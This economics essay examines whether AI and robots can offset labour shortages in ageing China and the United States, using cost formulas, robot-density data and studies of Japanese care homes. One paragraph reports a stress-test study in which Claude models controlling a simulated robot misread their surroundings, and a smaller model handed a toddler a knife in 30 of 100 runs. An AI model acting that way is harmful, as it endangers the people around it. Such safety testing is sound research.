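The model is of little use for studying lost workers, because it represents ageing as longer life and has two households follow each one in the next generation, so the workforce doubles every generation. China faces nearly the opposite. The model's result for interest rates is more useful because it holds whether or not AI raises wages.

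### Which workers AI replaces

Robots compete mostly with mid-career workers, while AI seems to compete more with younger ones. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies* (André and Schief, 2026) uses the OECD's international survey of adult skills to estimate how exposure to AI varies with age. Overall exposure, which includes both tasks AI could take over and tasks it could help with, peaks in mid-career. Exposure to automation alone is highest among younger workers and falls quickly with age, because experience tends to complement AI.

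This benefits 60-year-old managers, whose judgement may become more valuable and who may choose to retire later. In China, where youth unemployment is already high, automating junior office work could make it harder for graduates to get the experience that protects older workers.

Falck and Rohe (2026), economists at Germany's central bank, also find that in Germany, France, Italy and Spain the sectors dominated by manual tasks are the least exposed to AI. Ageing shifts spending towards services that are hard to speed up. Ian Goldin, an Oxford economist, gave the example of a massage, which customers don't want done faster. If old people spend more on care and less on cars, the sectors where machines raise productivity fastest become a smaller part of the economy.

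Older workers also find it harder to adjust to automation. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025) reports that older Americans are less resilient after losing a job and less likely to change occupation or sector. In *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models older displaced workers as more likely to give up looking for work and less likely to finish retraining. Ageing therefore makes rapid automation harder on workers even as it strengthens the reason to automate. André and Schief add that ageing societies may have fewer new firms and less movement between jobs, which would keep them from getting the full benefit of AI.

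### Pensions and spending

A robot can replace a worker's output without replacing the worker's pension contributions. In a pay-as-you-go scheme, where today's workers pay for today's pensioners,

average pension = contribution rate × average wage × workers per pensioner

With a contribution rate of 20%, a fall from three workers per pensioner to two cuts the pension from 60% of the average wage to 40%. Wages would have to rise by 50% to keep the pension's purchasing power unchanged, and higher output helps only to the extent that it raises wages. In Yango's example, with the same number of people at work, 10% more AI capital would raise output by 1.38% but contributions by only 0.35%, about a quarter as much. Governments could fill the gap by taxing profits or capital.

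Automation can replace lost workers' output without replacing all of their spending, because owners of capital tend to save more of an extra dollar than workers do. Where demand is strong, those savings can fund investment, so little demand is lost. In China, where household spending is weak and prices are flat, extra output that adds little to household income would probably push prices down or be exported. Pensioners with shares or savings would gain from automation directly, but few rural Chinese pensioners have much of either.

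### Galor and Morland on scarcity and AI

Two of the 45 experts the Financial Times consulted for *Five ways demographics are transforming the world economy* (Romei, 2026) disagreed about how much AI can help ageing economies. Oded Galor, an economist at Brown University, said that a scarcity of labour "will expedite the adoption of AI" and expected "incredible growth" to follow. He also attributes a significant part of income growth over the past 150 years to falling birth rates, because smaller families came with more education per child. Paul Morland, a British demographer, called it "very optimistic" to think that AI could solve the problem, arguing that if a productivity revolution were coming, "we'd already be seeing it."

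The robot evidence supports the first half of Galor's claim for factories. The evidence is less encouraging for AI, because Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing had no positive effect on computer imports or on patents for computers and software. AI can take over more tasks than earlier software could, so this finding may not apply to it, but a shortage of production workers gives a firm no obvious reason to automate its office work. Galor's historical argument also draws largely on a period when families went from many children to a few. Going from two children to one may not have the same effect, particularly in countries where most young people already spend many years in education.

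Morland bases his case on a long slowdown in productivity growth. Output per hour in developed economies grew by 4% a year from 1950 to 1973, 1.9% from 1973 to 2009 and 1.2% from 2009 to 2025, despite computers and the internet. This is a good reason not to assume that impressive technology always raises measured growth, but it is weak evidence about AI, because firms had no generative AI to use for most of the 2009 to 2025 period. In the same article, Christophe André, who co-wrote the OECD paper on AI and age, took a middle position, saying that technology can help but will probably not prevent a slowdown in growth per person "unless the most optimistic hopes about AI materialise."

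## When is a machine cheaper than a worker?

Robots can do about a third of the work that Americans do for pay, but they cost less than people for only 0.3% of it. Both estimates come from *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The second estimate matters more for jobs, because a firm has little reason to replace a worker with a more expensive machine. The cost figure also depends heavily on assumptions about prices, wages and how many hours a machine works.

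### Anthropic's robot exposure index

The index covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 US occupations. It counts any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts as a robot, which includes self-driving cars and warehouse vehicles as well as factory arms. Claude sorted the tasks into four levels:

- Robots cannot do the task.
- Robots can do it only in a setting built for them, such as an assembly line.
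- Robots can do it in a fairly orderly place where people also work, such as a warehouse.
- Robots can do it where conditions change unpredictably, such as on a street.

최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports that physical tasks fill 46% of American working time and that robots can do 74% of them, or 34% of all working time. Robots can do most of this work only in limited settings, so a firm would often have to rearrange the workplace first. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to automation, but robots can do little of a nurse's or a general repairer's work even under tightly controlled conditions.

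Anthropic then estimated the annual cost of having robots do as much work as one person. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026) lists the costs as purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots are competitive, and they can do 97% of its tasks. They are not competitive in welding. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result, and automating all of that costs about five times as much as the person.

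The 0.3% is the share of remaining human work on which a firm could save money by using a robot today. It is small even though factories already use millions of robots, probably in part because the index covers tasks that people still do. Car makers automated most of their spot welding long ago, so it now takes up little of workers' time. The share would be small in any economy where firms had already bought the robots that saved them money.

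All these figures rest on Claude's estimates of how long each task takes, what robots can do and what they cost, not on measurements in workplaces. Claude sometimes judged a robot's ability from similar tasks. Other estimates differ a lot. According to Eagle Forum, a conservative American group, the McKinsey Global Institute puts the share of US working hours that today's robots could handle at 13%, compared with Anthropic's 34%.

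Asking more AI models would not settle the matter because they can share the same errors, so Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, compared a language model's ratings of nearly 19,000 tasks with actual technology use. They found that countries with more exposed physical work in manufacturing do use more robots. Anthropic did a comparable check using historical data and found that wages and employment fell further behind over the past 50 years in jobs more exposed to robots. This gives some support to the ranking of jobs, although competition from imports hit many of the same factory jobs. It doesn't show whether the cost-competitive share is 0.3% or 3%.

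### The break-even formula

A firm can make the same comparison for a single machine:

cost per hour = (annualised purchase cost + upkeep + supervision) ÷ human-equivalent hours

Human-equivalent hours are the hours a person would need to do what the machine does in a year. A machine that runs for 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed provides 2,000 human-equivalent hours. The machine saves money if its cost per human-equivalent hour is below the hourly cost of labour, which includes payroll taxes and benefits as well as wages.

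The annualised purchase cost spreads the price over the machine's life and adds interest:

annualised cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the interest rate and n is the life in years. Take an invented system that costs $100,000 and lasts five years, with interest at 8%. Its annualised cost is about $25,000, of which $5,000 is interest. With $10,000 a year of upkeep, 2,000 human-equivalent hours and no supervision, it costs about $17.50 an hour. A $30,000 system with $3,000 of upkeep costs about $5.30 an hour.

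The number of hours matters as much as the price. The table keeps upkeep and working life the same and changes only the hours.

| System | 1,000 hours a year | 2,000 hours | 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, with $10,000 upkeep | $35.00 | $17.50 | $8.80 |
| $30,000, with $3,000 upkeep | $10.50 | $5.30 | $2.60 |

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, explains why they differ so much. The consultancy Roland Berger's $2 estimate covers energy, software, networking and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12. Reports from early industrial deployments, where robots stand idle for much of the day and need a lot of supervision, give more than $35.

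The most useful American figures come from a cost model that Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Digit, published in a stock market filing. The company expects its next robot to cost about $400,000 over a five-year life. That is $40 an hour if the robot works one shift a day and $20 if it works two, compared with $30 for a worker, so it has to work about 2,700 hours a year to break even.

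This may be too favourable to the robot. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one person. If that is true of Agility's robot and the filing does not already allow for it, the two-shift cost doubles to $40 per human-equivalent hour. Each robot would then have to work more than 5,300 hours a year to break even, or nearly 15 hours every day. Agility's robots have so far worked about 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, roughly what 33 full-time workers do in a year, so there is little evidence on whether they could keep to such a schedule.

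### Cheap robots and low wages

Agility's $30 an hour is a reasonable benchmark for American warehouse and basic factory work, though skilled trades cost more. Chinese labour costs vary widely by region and type of firm. Suppose a Chinese factory worker costs $7 an hour including social insurance, which is a rough assumption, not an official figure.

At those rates, the $100,000 system saves an American factory $12.50 an hour but costs a Chinese factory $10.50 an hour more than it saves. The $30,000 system saves the Chinese factory about $1.70 an hour, but if labour cost $5 an hour, the factory would lose a little money by using it.

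Rearranged, the formula gives the most a firm should pay for a system. If upkeep is a tenth of the price and the system does 2,000 hours of work a year, each dollar of hourly labour cost justifies spending about $5,700. The limit is therefore about $171,000 for the American factory and about $40,000 for the Chinese one. A country with low wages can still automate quickly if its robots are cheap enough.

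Chinese robot makers have been cutting prices fast. Unitree launched its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025. These prices are for basic versions without dexterous hands, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a robot that can do factory work. For comparison, Minevich uses $90,000 as the price of an industrial robot in an American example.

In these examples, China's cheaper robots only partly offset its lower wages, which reduce the savings from automation. Automating cuts the American factory's hourly cost by about 42% and the Chinese factory's by 25%, even though the American system costs more than three times as much. If the American factory could buy the Chinese factory's $30,000 system, it would save nearly $25 an hour. On cost alone, American firms therefore have more reason to automate, so China's rapid adoption of robots must be partly due to other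 factors, including subsidies.

Long working hours lower the hourly cost of a robot. A Chinese employee working 48.3 hours a week for 50 weeks works about 2,400 hours a year. A robot that works the same hours spreads its cost over more hours, and the cost of the $30,000 system drops to about $4.40 an hour.

Existing equipment also helps. Garg and colleagues used a model to assess whether current technology could take over a meaningful part of a task in a way that made economic sense in each of 124 economies. China had the highest share of such tasks, at 61.6%. The model's explanations suggest that automation is easier where firms already have machinery, digital records and connected systems.

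That estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 0.3%, even after allowing for the software that the Atlas also includes. In high-income countries, physical work makes up about a quarter of the tasks the Atlas counts as exposed. If the same is true of China, physical automation makes economic sense for about 15% of all tasks there. The Atlas counts a task when a machine can take over part of the labour, while Anthropic estimates the cost of robots that do as much as a person. Even with that difference, a fiftyfold gap suggests that both numbers are rough.

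### Integration and reliability

A robot often costs less than its integration, the job of fitting it to a particular site. Integration includes grippers, parts feeders, safety guards, programming and links to other machines. Robots are standard products, so their price falls as makers build more of them, but integration is mostly skilled work that engineers have to repeat for each new task.

Suppose the $30,000 robot needs $70,000 of integration. Its cost rises from $5.30 to about $14 an hour, which is still less than half the American labour cost but twice the Chinese one. The Chinese factory could spend only about $14,000 on integration before the robot cost more than a worker, while the American factory could spend nearly $200,000. Integration costs less in China because engineers are paid less there. Installing the same set-up many times also lowers the cost per production line, because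 the design work can be spread over dozens of lines. A small workshop that changes products every month has to pay for much of the integration again each time.

Failures make a machine more expensive because someone has to deal with them. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* describes a November 2026 test in which a two-armed robot ran programs that Claude had helped to write. The robot succeeded in 92.1% of attempts across eight tasks, which is impressive for programs that ran without the model's help but would be poor on a production line. A job with ten steps, each with a 92.1% chance of success, would succeed only 44% of the time.

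A robot that makes one attempt a minute and fails at the same rate would fail almost five times an hour. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, that takes about nine and a half minutes of every hour, which costs $4.75 at American rates and $1.10 at the assumed Chinese ones. Including that labour, the $30,000 system costs about $10 an hour in the United States and $6.40 in China. Low wages reduce the saving from each robot, but they also make an unreliable robot cheaper to look after. These figures leave out damaged goods and stopped production lines, which can cost far more than the worker's time.

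The risk of accidents can also make robots more expensive to use, especially outside factories. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models controlling a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models nearly always gave safe answers to written questions about the same situations, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But an employer whose robot works near people may need safety guards, slower movement or a human supervisor, all of which raise the cost per hour.

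AI is starting to make the programming part of integration cheaper. In August 2025, Anthropic asked teams of employees with no robotics expertise to do tasks with a robot dog. The Claude model of the time could not do them alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, a newer model working alone did all the tasks that the human teams had completed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. This doesn't make grippers or safety guards cheaper, and robot dogs are not factory equipment. But if engineers' time is a large part of the cost of integration, that cost could fall much faster than it has in the past.

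### How long until robots are cheaper?

Anthropic estimates that it will take 40 years for robots to become cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks. This assumes that robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, which amounts to a 70% fall over 40 years. A 20% fall, which would take about seven years, would raise the share of working time for which robots are cost-competitive only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

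The date depends heavily on the assumption that prices fall by 3% a year. A 70% drop would take less than 12 years if prices fell by 10% a year, and five and a half years at 20%. Recent price cuts by Chinese makers make 3% look too slow, at least for humanoids. But new products often get cheaper quickly at first and more slowly later, and some of the cuts may reflect subsidies or firms selling at a loss to win customers.

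Cheaper hardware alone would not be enough, however. If the robot accounts for half the cost of a working system, even a free robot would only halve the total. A price war among robot makers could therefore leave the cost-competitive share well below 10% unless integration and supervision also get cheaper.

Wages also matter, and Anthropic's projection holds them fixed. If labour costs rose by 2% a year while robot prices fell by 3%, the cost of a robot relative to a worker would fall 70% in 24 years rather than 40 years. A shrinking workforce could therefore bring the date forward, particularly in China in the 2040s, but only if the scarcity of workers raises their pay. There is little sign of that in China today.

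Anthropic also holds the content of jobs fixed, but firms can redesign a product or split up a job to suit a machine. It estimates from historical progress that robots each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them. At that pace, the share of physical work they can do would rise from 74% to only about 79% in ten years, so in the near term costs matter more than new abilities. Recent advances in AI could speed this up, and Anthropic also ran a scenario with faster progress, but robot forecasts have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household would have one by 2020.

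The forty-year estimate is therefore best read as a projection that assumes the future resembles the past. Given how fast robot prices and programming costs are changing, 10 to 25 years seems at least as plausible. Firms would automate packing and other repetitive work in orderly places well before the rest.

### Why software is cheaper to extend

AI software needs little new equipment, because most office workers already have a computer. Many users can also run the same software at once, so they can share the cost of setting it up.

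If a document-processing system costs $100,000 to set up and lasts five years, again with interest at 8%, its set-up cost is $12.50 an hour when it does the work of one clerk. This falls to $1.25 per clerk-hour for ten clerks, and to about one cent for a supplier that sells the same system to firms with 1,000 clerks between them. A factory, by contrast, usually needs about ten times as much equipment for robots to do the work of ten people. The software's fixed cost per worker becomes very small at scale, although it still has running costs and someone may have to check its output.

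Small users don't get that advantage if they need a system of their own. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) found that 36% of jobs in US non-farm businesses had at least one task that computer vision, software that interprets images, could do, but only 8% had one that was worth automating. Many firms were too small to reach what the researchers call "minimum viable scale", the point at which a system costs the same as the people it replaces. In MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*, Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, took the result as a sign that AI would spread gradually. General AI models can now interpret images without special training for each task, which cuts the fixed cost, so the 8% is probably out of date.

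Anthropic estimates that about 80% of American job tasks, by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models. Robots account for 34%, so at least 46% of working time is exposed to language models alone. Employers can try language models on that work without buying a machine.

Low cost hasn't brought immediate adoption. In separate research, Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could speed up in theory with the tasks people used Claude for at work. In theory, a model could help someone work at least twice as fast on 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative jobs. Actual use of Claude covered only 33% of tasks in the computing group. Counting other companies' models would raise that figure, but some of the gap comes from legal limits, missing links to other software and the need for a person to check the results. For example,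 a model could in theory speed up authorising a drug refill, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

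## Can machines fill the gaps in factories, transport and elder care?

Machines come closest to filling labour gaps in factories. In driving and delivery, they mostly compete with people who want the work, and in elder care they help carers but replace few of them.

### Factories

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). American factories installed almost 38,500, enough to overtake Japan as the second-largest market. The IFR is the robot industry's trade association and gets its numbers largely from suppliers. Its figures cover reprogrammable machines with at least three axes of movement, which are mostly robot arms, so they leave out warehouse vehicles and self-driving cars.

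*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) reports that 4.66 million factory robots were at work worldwide at the end of 2024, with 43.5% of them, or about 2.03 million, in China. The United States had 393,700, according to Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025). The newest density figures imply that the totals grew in 2025 to roughly 2.35 million in China and 410,000 in the United States. That is a net increase of about 320,000 robots in China and fewer than 20,000 in the United States, where about half of the new robots replaced old ones.

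Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. In 2025 it was 323 in the United States, the eighth highest in the world, and 193 in China, the nineteenth, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), which reports IFR data. China's density has risen by 147% since 2020.

Many articles still put China ahead of the United States in robot density, because the IFR used to divide China's robots by too few workers. The blogger ameliakmichael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, found the error by calculating the number of workers from the IFR's own figures. For 2023, the IFR reported 1.76 million robots in China and a density of 470 per 10,000 workers, which implies only about 37 million factory workers. That is close to the official count for "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy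 that omits private companies. China's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed.

The IFR has since switched to newer Chinese labour data. *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* puts China's density for 2024 at 166, where the association had earlier published 567. The table shows how much density depends on the number of workers counted. Its worker counts are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of robots by the density.

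| Year of data | Chinese workers counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as first published | about 37 million | 470 | 295 |
| 2024, as first published | about 36 million | 567 | 307 |
| 2024, revised | about 122 million | 166 | 307 |
| 2025 | probably about the same | 193 | 323 |

The blogger's estimate of China's robot density, 167, is close to the IFR's 166 partly by coincidence. The blogger's figure is for 2023 and leaves out the self-employed. The IFR's figure is for a year later, when China had more robots, and its denominator of 122 million seems to include the self-employed. Without them, China's density in 2025 would be about 224. American factories are still ahead on that basis, but by less than the official figures suggest.

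### Do factory robots cover the loss of workers?

China's working-age population fell by 6.6 million in 2025. About 14% of people that age work in manufacturing, so if factories bore a proportional share of the fall, they lost roughly 950,000 workers. The 320,000 extra robots would make up for that loss if each did the work of three people. If each did the work of five, the lower of the two rates assumed earlier for robots installed because of ageing, they would do the work of 1.6 million people.

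On these rough numbers, China is already adding factory robots faster than it is losing factory workers to ageing. Some of the extra robots may be raising output, and factories probably lose more than their share of workers because many young people avoid them. Even so, it is hard to argue that all of these robots are filling vacant jobs.

Differences between industries also suggest that a lack of workers only partly explains the demand for robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics firms installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900 (up 38%) and metal and machinery firms 78,700 (up 44%). China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) reports that installations in food and beverages fell by 37%, after rising 86% the year before. Swings like these follow investment, and in cars the growth of electric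 vehicles, rather than sudden changes in how easily factories can hire. The IFR's president credits the national robotics strategy for China's modernisation, though the association also expects labour shortages to keep driving demand.

China's present pace of robot installation would not be enough for the 2040s, however. If a robot lasts about 12 years and factories keep installing 354,000 a year, the stock will level off at about 4.2 million in the late 2030s, when every new robot will replace an old one. Shortly afterwards, the loss of working-age people jumps to 12 million a year. Annual installations have to grow for the stock to keep rising. The IFR expects them to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029, which would take them to between 430,000 and 520,000.

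American factories have a much smaller demographic gap to fill, since the working-age population is roughly stable for the next decade. If each robot does the work of five people, the yearly increase in American robots does the work of fewer than 100,000 people, in an industry that employs nearly 13 million. The car industry is still the biggest buyer, with 13,500 robots in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), but its purchases fell slightly, and the growth came from food companies and from outside manufacturing. Cheaper integration could speed up adoption. For now, robots can do little for an employer who lacks a machinist or a repairer, because those jobs combine many tasks that robots do badly or expensively.

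### Warehouses

Suppliers sold 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics worldwide in 2025, 21% more than the year before, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most of them move goods inside warehouses, factories and other buildings. The IFR bases these figures on a sample of 238 suppliers, does not scale them up to the whole industry and warns against comparing one year's report with another's. Sales figures can also miss robots that companies build for themselves. Amazon, which builds many of its own, announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot.

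In the United States, most firms that use these robots now rent them. Renting lets small warehouses try a few machines in a busy season.

Warehouse robots mainly reduce walking, by bringing shelves to the workers who pick out the goods. Whether they fill vacancies depends on how the warehouse uses the time saved. Staff turnover in American warehouses is high, so an operator can shrink its workforce for years without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace people who leave. To the firm, this looks like filling vacancies with robots, but it also leaves fewer openings for people looking for a first job.

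### Driving and delivery

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, operate commercially in both countries but still do far less work than human drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had about 3,000 cars in early 2026 and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. At two trips an hour and a 40-hour week, that is the work of about 5,000 full-time drivers. The Chinese internet company Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. At the same rate and a Chinese working week of 48 hours, that is the work of about 2,600 drivers. China had by then issued more than seven million licences to ride-hailing drivers, though many of them drive part-time. Both fleets have been growing quickly, so these figures will soon be out of date.

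These cars still need human help. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as unusual roadworks, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a path but does not steer. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Covering 70 posts day and night takes about 300 full-time staff, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40. Each of these staff supports cars that do the work of about 17 drivers. Pony.ai, a Chinese competitor, was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 cars by the end of 2025.

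Robotaxi companies also employ cleaners, mechanics and people who charge the cars, so the total labour saving is smaller than these ratios suggest. Waymo also has remote staff in the Philippines, so from an American driver's point of view, those jobs have left the country.

There is little sign that robotaxis fill a gap in China, where they take fares from drivers who may have few other ways to earn a living. The case is better for American long-haul trucking. Driverless trucks would take over the motorway stretch, which is the part of the job that people most often quit, and local drivers could do the rest and sleep at home. The truck developer Aurora began driverless commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with a handful of trucks. How quickly the service grows depends partly on state rules about self-driving vehicles.

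Parcel delivery could affect many more Chinese workers. Liu Qiangdong, founder of the online retailer JD.com, has said that robots will make its 700,000 couriers unnecessary. That is unlikely to happen in the next few years. If JD.com had bought every transport and logistics robot in the IFR's worldwide count for 2025, it would have had one for every six couriers, and most of those robots work only indoors.

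A courier's job also has several parts. Small driverless vans can take parcels from a depot to a neighbourhood along a fixed route at low speed. A person or robot then has to get through the gate, take the lift, find the right door and decide what to do if the customer is out. Parcel lockers avoid much of this because customers collect the parcels themselves. A retailer could therefore use considerably fewer couriers without needing robots that can climb stairs, though the service would be worse.

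Other jobs in China also have worse labour shortages than courier work. If all 700,000 couriers moved to other jobs, they would offset less than six weeks of the decline in the working-age population. Their move would still help if they went to factories or care homes that could not hire enough staff. But with youth unemployment at 17%, many would more likely compete for the remaining driving and delivery work.

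### Elder care

Care robots mostly assist staff. Japanese nursing homes use three main kinds. Transfer aids help a carer lift a resident from a bed to a chair, and some are frames the carer wears. Mobility robots help residents walk or bathe. Monitoring robots use sensors to track residents and alert staff when someone gets out of bed or may be in trouble. Frail people still need another person to wash and dress them.

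Very few robots are sold for care in private homes. The IFR recorded 536 sales worldwide in 2024, compared with about 20 million for consumer robots of all kinds, nearly all of which do household chores. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) explains that care robots have to cope with less orderly surroundings and meet higher standards of safety and reliability. A lifting robot that stops halfway, for example, could injure someone.

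The best evidence on how robots affect care work comes from a series of studies of Japanese nursing homes by the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka. Japan is a useful case because its population aged early and its government has subsidised care robots. Stanford FSI's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan’s Aging Society* reports that, in a simple comparison, homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than homes without. All of the difference was among non-regular employees, such as part-time and temporary workers.

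But homes with robots also seemed to be better managed. A good manager may both buy robots and find it easier to hire, so the robots might not be the reason for the extra staff. To address this, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, used differences in robot subsidies between parts of Japan. Generous subsidies made homes more likely to adopt robots whatever the quality of their managers, so the researchers could isolate how staffing changed with the robot adoption that was due to subsidies.

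They found that robots increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier for homes to keep staff. The monthly wages of regular nurses fell, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the work had become less of a burden. Nurses who work fewer night shifts, for example, earn less extra pay. Homes may also have needed their regular nurses less and so been able to pay them less. The researchers also assume that subsidies affect staffing only through robots. If the places with the most generous subsidies also helped nursing homes recruit in other ways, the estimated effect of robots would include some of the effect of that help.

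Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, followed the same homes over time and recorded which robots each home used and for which tasks. Employment and retention again rose with robot adoption, most clearly for non-regular care workers and for monitoring robots. As robots took over more of a task, carers spent more of their effort on what the researchers call "human touch" work. Homes with robots also reported less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure ulcers (sores from lying or sitting too long in one position), both common measures of the quality of care.

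Mobility robots, however, were associated with more falls, as Lee and colleagues note in a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank. They suggest that frail residents can fall when they use new equipment to move around more. Some extra falls may be acceptable for residents who would otherwise stay in bed, but a broken hip at 85 is often the start of a serious decline.

The newest version, by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), again finds less difficulty in keeping staff and more employment on flexible contracts. Stanford APARC presented it under the title *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*. The claim that robots ease shortages without displacing workers goes a little too far if it is meant to cover all workers. Lee has said that robots were associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced staff and less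 demand for experienced staff, according to Engineers Ireland's *Using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention*. A home that replaces one full-time carer with two half-time carers employs more people but provides no more hours of care.

Even if the extra staff do bring extra hours, this is an unusual way to ease a national labour shortage, because the robots did not allow homes to run with fewer people. They seem to have made the work bearable for people who would otherwise have quit, and easy enough for part-timers who might not have taken it. That helps a country with people on the edge of the workforce, such as parents of young children or healthy 65-year-olds. If the extra carers would have worked elsewhere anyway, the homes are only drawing staff away from other employers.

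The retention result is probably the most relevant one for the United States, where many care providers can't simply raise wages to keep staff. Making the job less painful is one of the few other ways to keep them. But care homes have to pay for the robots, and Japanese homes had subsidies. In rural China, many old people can't pay for care of any kind, so a lifting aid is no help unless someone also pays for a carer to use it.

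### Humanoids

Suppliers sold about 7,000 humanoid robots taller than 140 cm worldwide in 2025, according to the IFR. Most current uses are narrow, and many of the robots need a person to control them remotely. Remote control moves a job to another place without eliminating it, although one operator might eventually look after several robots. The IFR also says humanoids lack a strong business case, particularly in industry. Its members include makers of conventional robots, which compete with humanoids, but its judgement agrees with the cost figures that Agility Robotics has published for its own robot.

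American production of humanoid robots is growing from a very low base. *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Tesla has begun making its Optimus humanoid on a former car line in Fremont, California, and that Agility has more than $300 million in committed orders from customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. If customers pay about $400,000 per robot, which is what Agility expects its next model to cost over its life, those orders amount to roughly 750 robots. Alexander concludes that humanoids are still mostly used for demonstrations, while wheeled robots, arms and software do the practical work.

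The bank Barclays expects China's labour force to shrink by about 37 million over the next decade and thinks humanoid robots could offset as much as 60% of that decline, according to eWeek's *China’s ‘Decade of the Robot’ Could Bring 24M Humanoids by 2035* (2026). In the bank's optimistic scenario, China has 24 million humanoids by 2035.

Sixty per cent of 37 million workers is 22.2 million, so each of the 24 million robots would have to replace about 0.9 of a worker. That would be hard for today's robots but may be feasible for those of 2035. A robot working at half a person's speed would need to run about 4,400 hours a year, or 12 hours every day, to do 0.9 of a Chinese employee's 2,400 hours. If two humanoids still equal one person, as JPMorgan estimates they do now, the offset falls from 60% to about a third.

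The number of robots is much harder to reach. Barclays says that China accounted for 85% of humanoid installations in 2025, which would be about 6,000 of the 7,000 in the IFR's count. To reach a total of 24 million by 2035, Chinese installations would have to more than double every year for ten years, ending at about 13 million a year. That is 36 times the number of industrial robots China now installs annually. The world has only 5 million industrial robots, more than 60 years after General Motors first used one.

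The forecast is very sensitive to the growth rate. New products can double every year for a while, and smartphones show that Chinese factories can make complicated devices in enormous numbers. But if installations grew by 60% a year, which would still be exceptional, China would have about 1.7 million humanoids in 2035. If each did the work of 0.9 of a person, they would offset about 4% of the fall in the labour force. An offset of 60% is therefore best treated as an upper limit, and a single-digit share seems more likely.

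The fall of 37 million also assumes that the share of people in the labour force stays near 65%, but China's higher retirement ages should raise that share. The rough upper limit given earlier was 30 to 43 million people delaying retirement by 2041. The first ten years of the fifteen-year reform would account for two-thirds of that, or 20 to 29 million. A law already in force could therefore keep nearly as many people at work as 24 million humanoids would replace, or more, at far lower cost. The robots alone would cost $720 billion at $30,000 each.

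Barclays names agriculture and health care among the sectors where humanoids could help, but it expects the first ones to go to warehouses, logistics centres and factories. Service industries and some households would follow in the 2030s. This sequence suits the technology, since a warehouse is more orderly than a nursing home, but humanoids would arrive first in the places that already have the most other robots.

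### Cheap AI and scarce hands

AI is cheapest to use in offices, but many of the unfilled jobs involve physical or personal work, such as repairing machines and looking after old people, where robots rarely cost less than a person. In China, software could take over the office jobs that young graduates are waiting for while doing little to help factories that lack experienced machine operators.

Some displaced office workers will move to jobs that are short of workers, but a 50-year-old accountant who becomes a care assistant takes a large pay cut and has to do physically hard work. Japan's experience is mildly encouraging, because robots there seem to have made care work more accessible to beginners and part-timers.

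Software can also free up time inside physical jobs. If nurses spend a fifth of each shift on records and AI halves that, ten nurses together save the equivalent of one nurse's full shift. The monitoring robots in Japan, which had the clearest link with employment, are closer to this kind of help than to a mechanical carer, since they mainly watch and send alerts.

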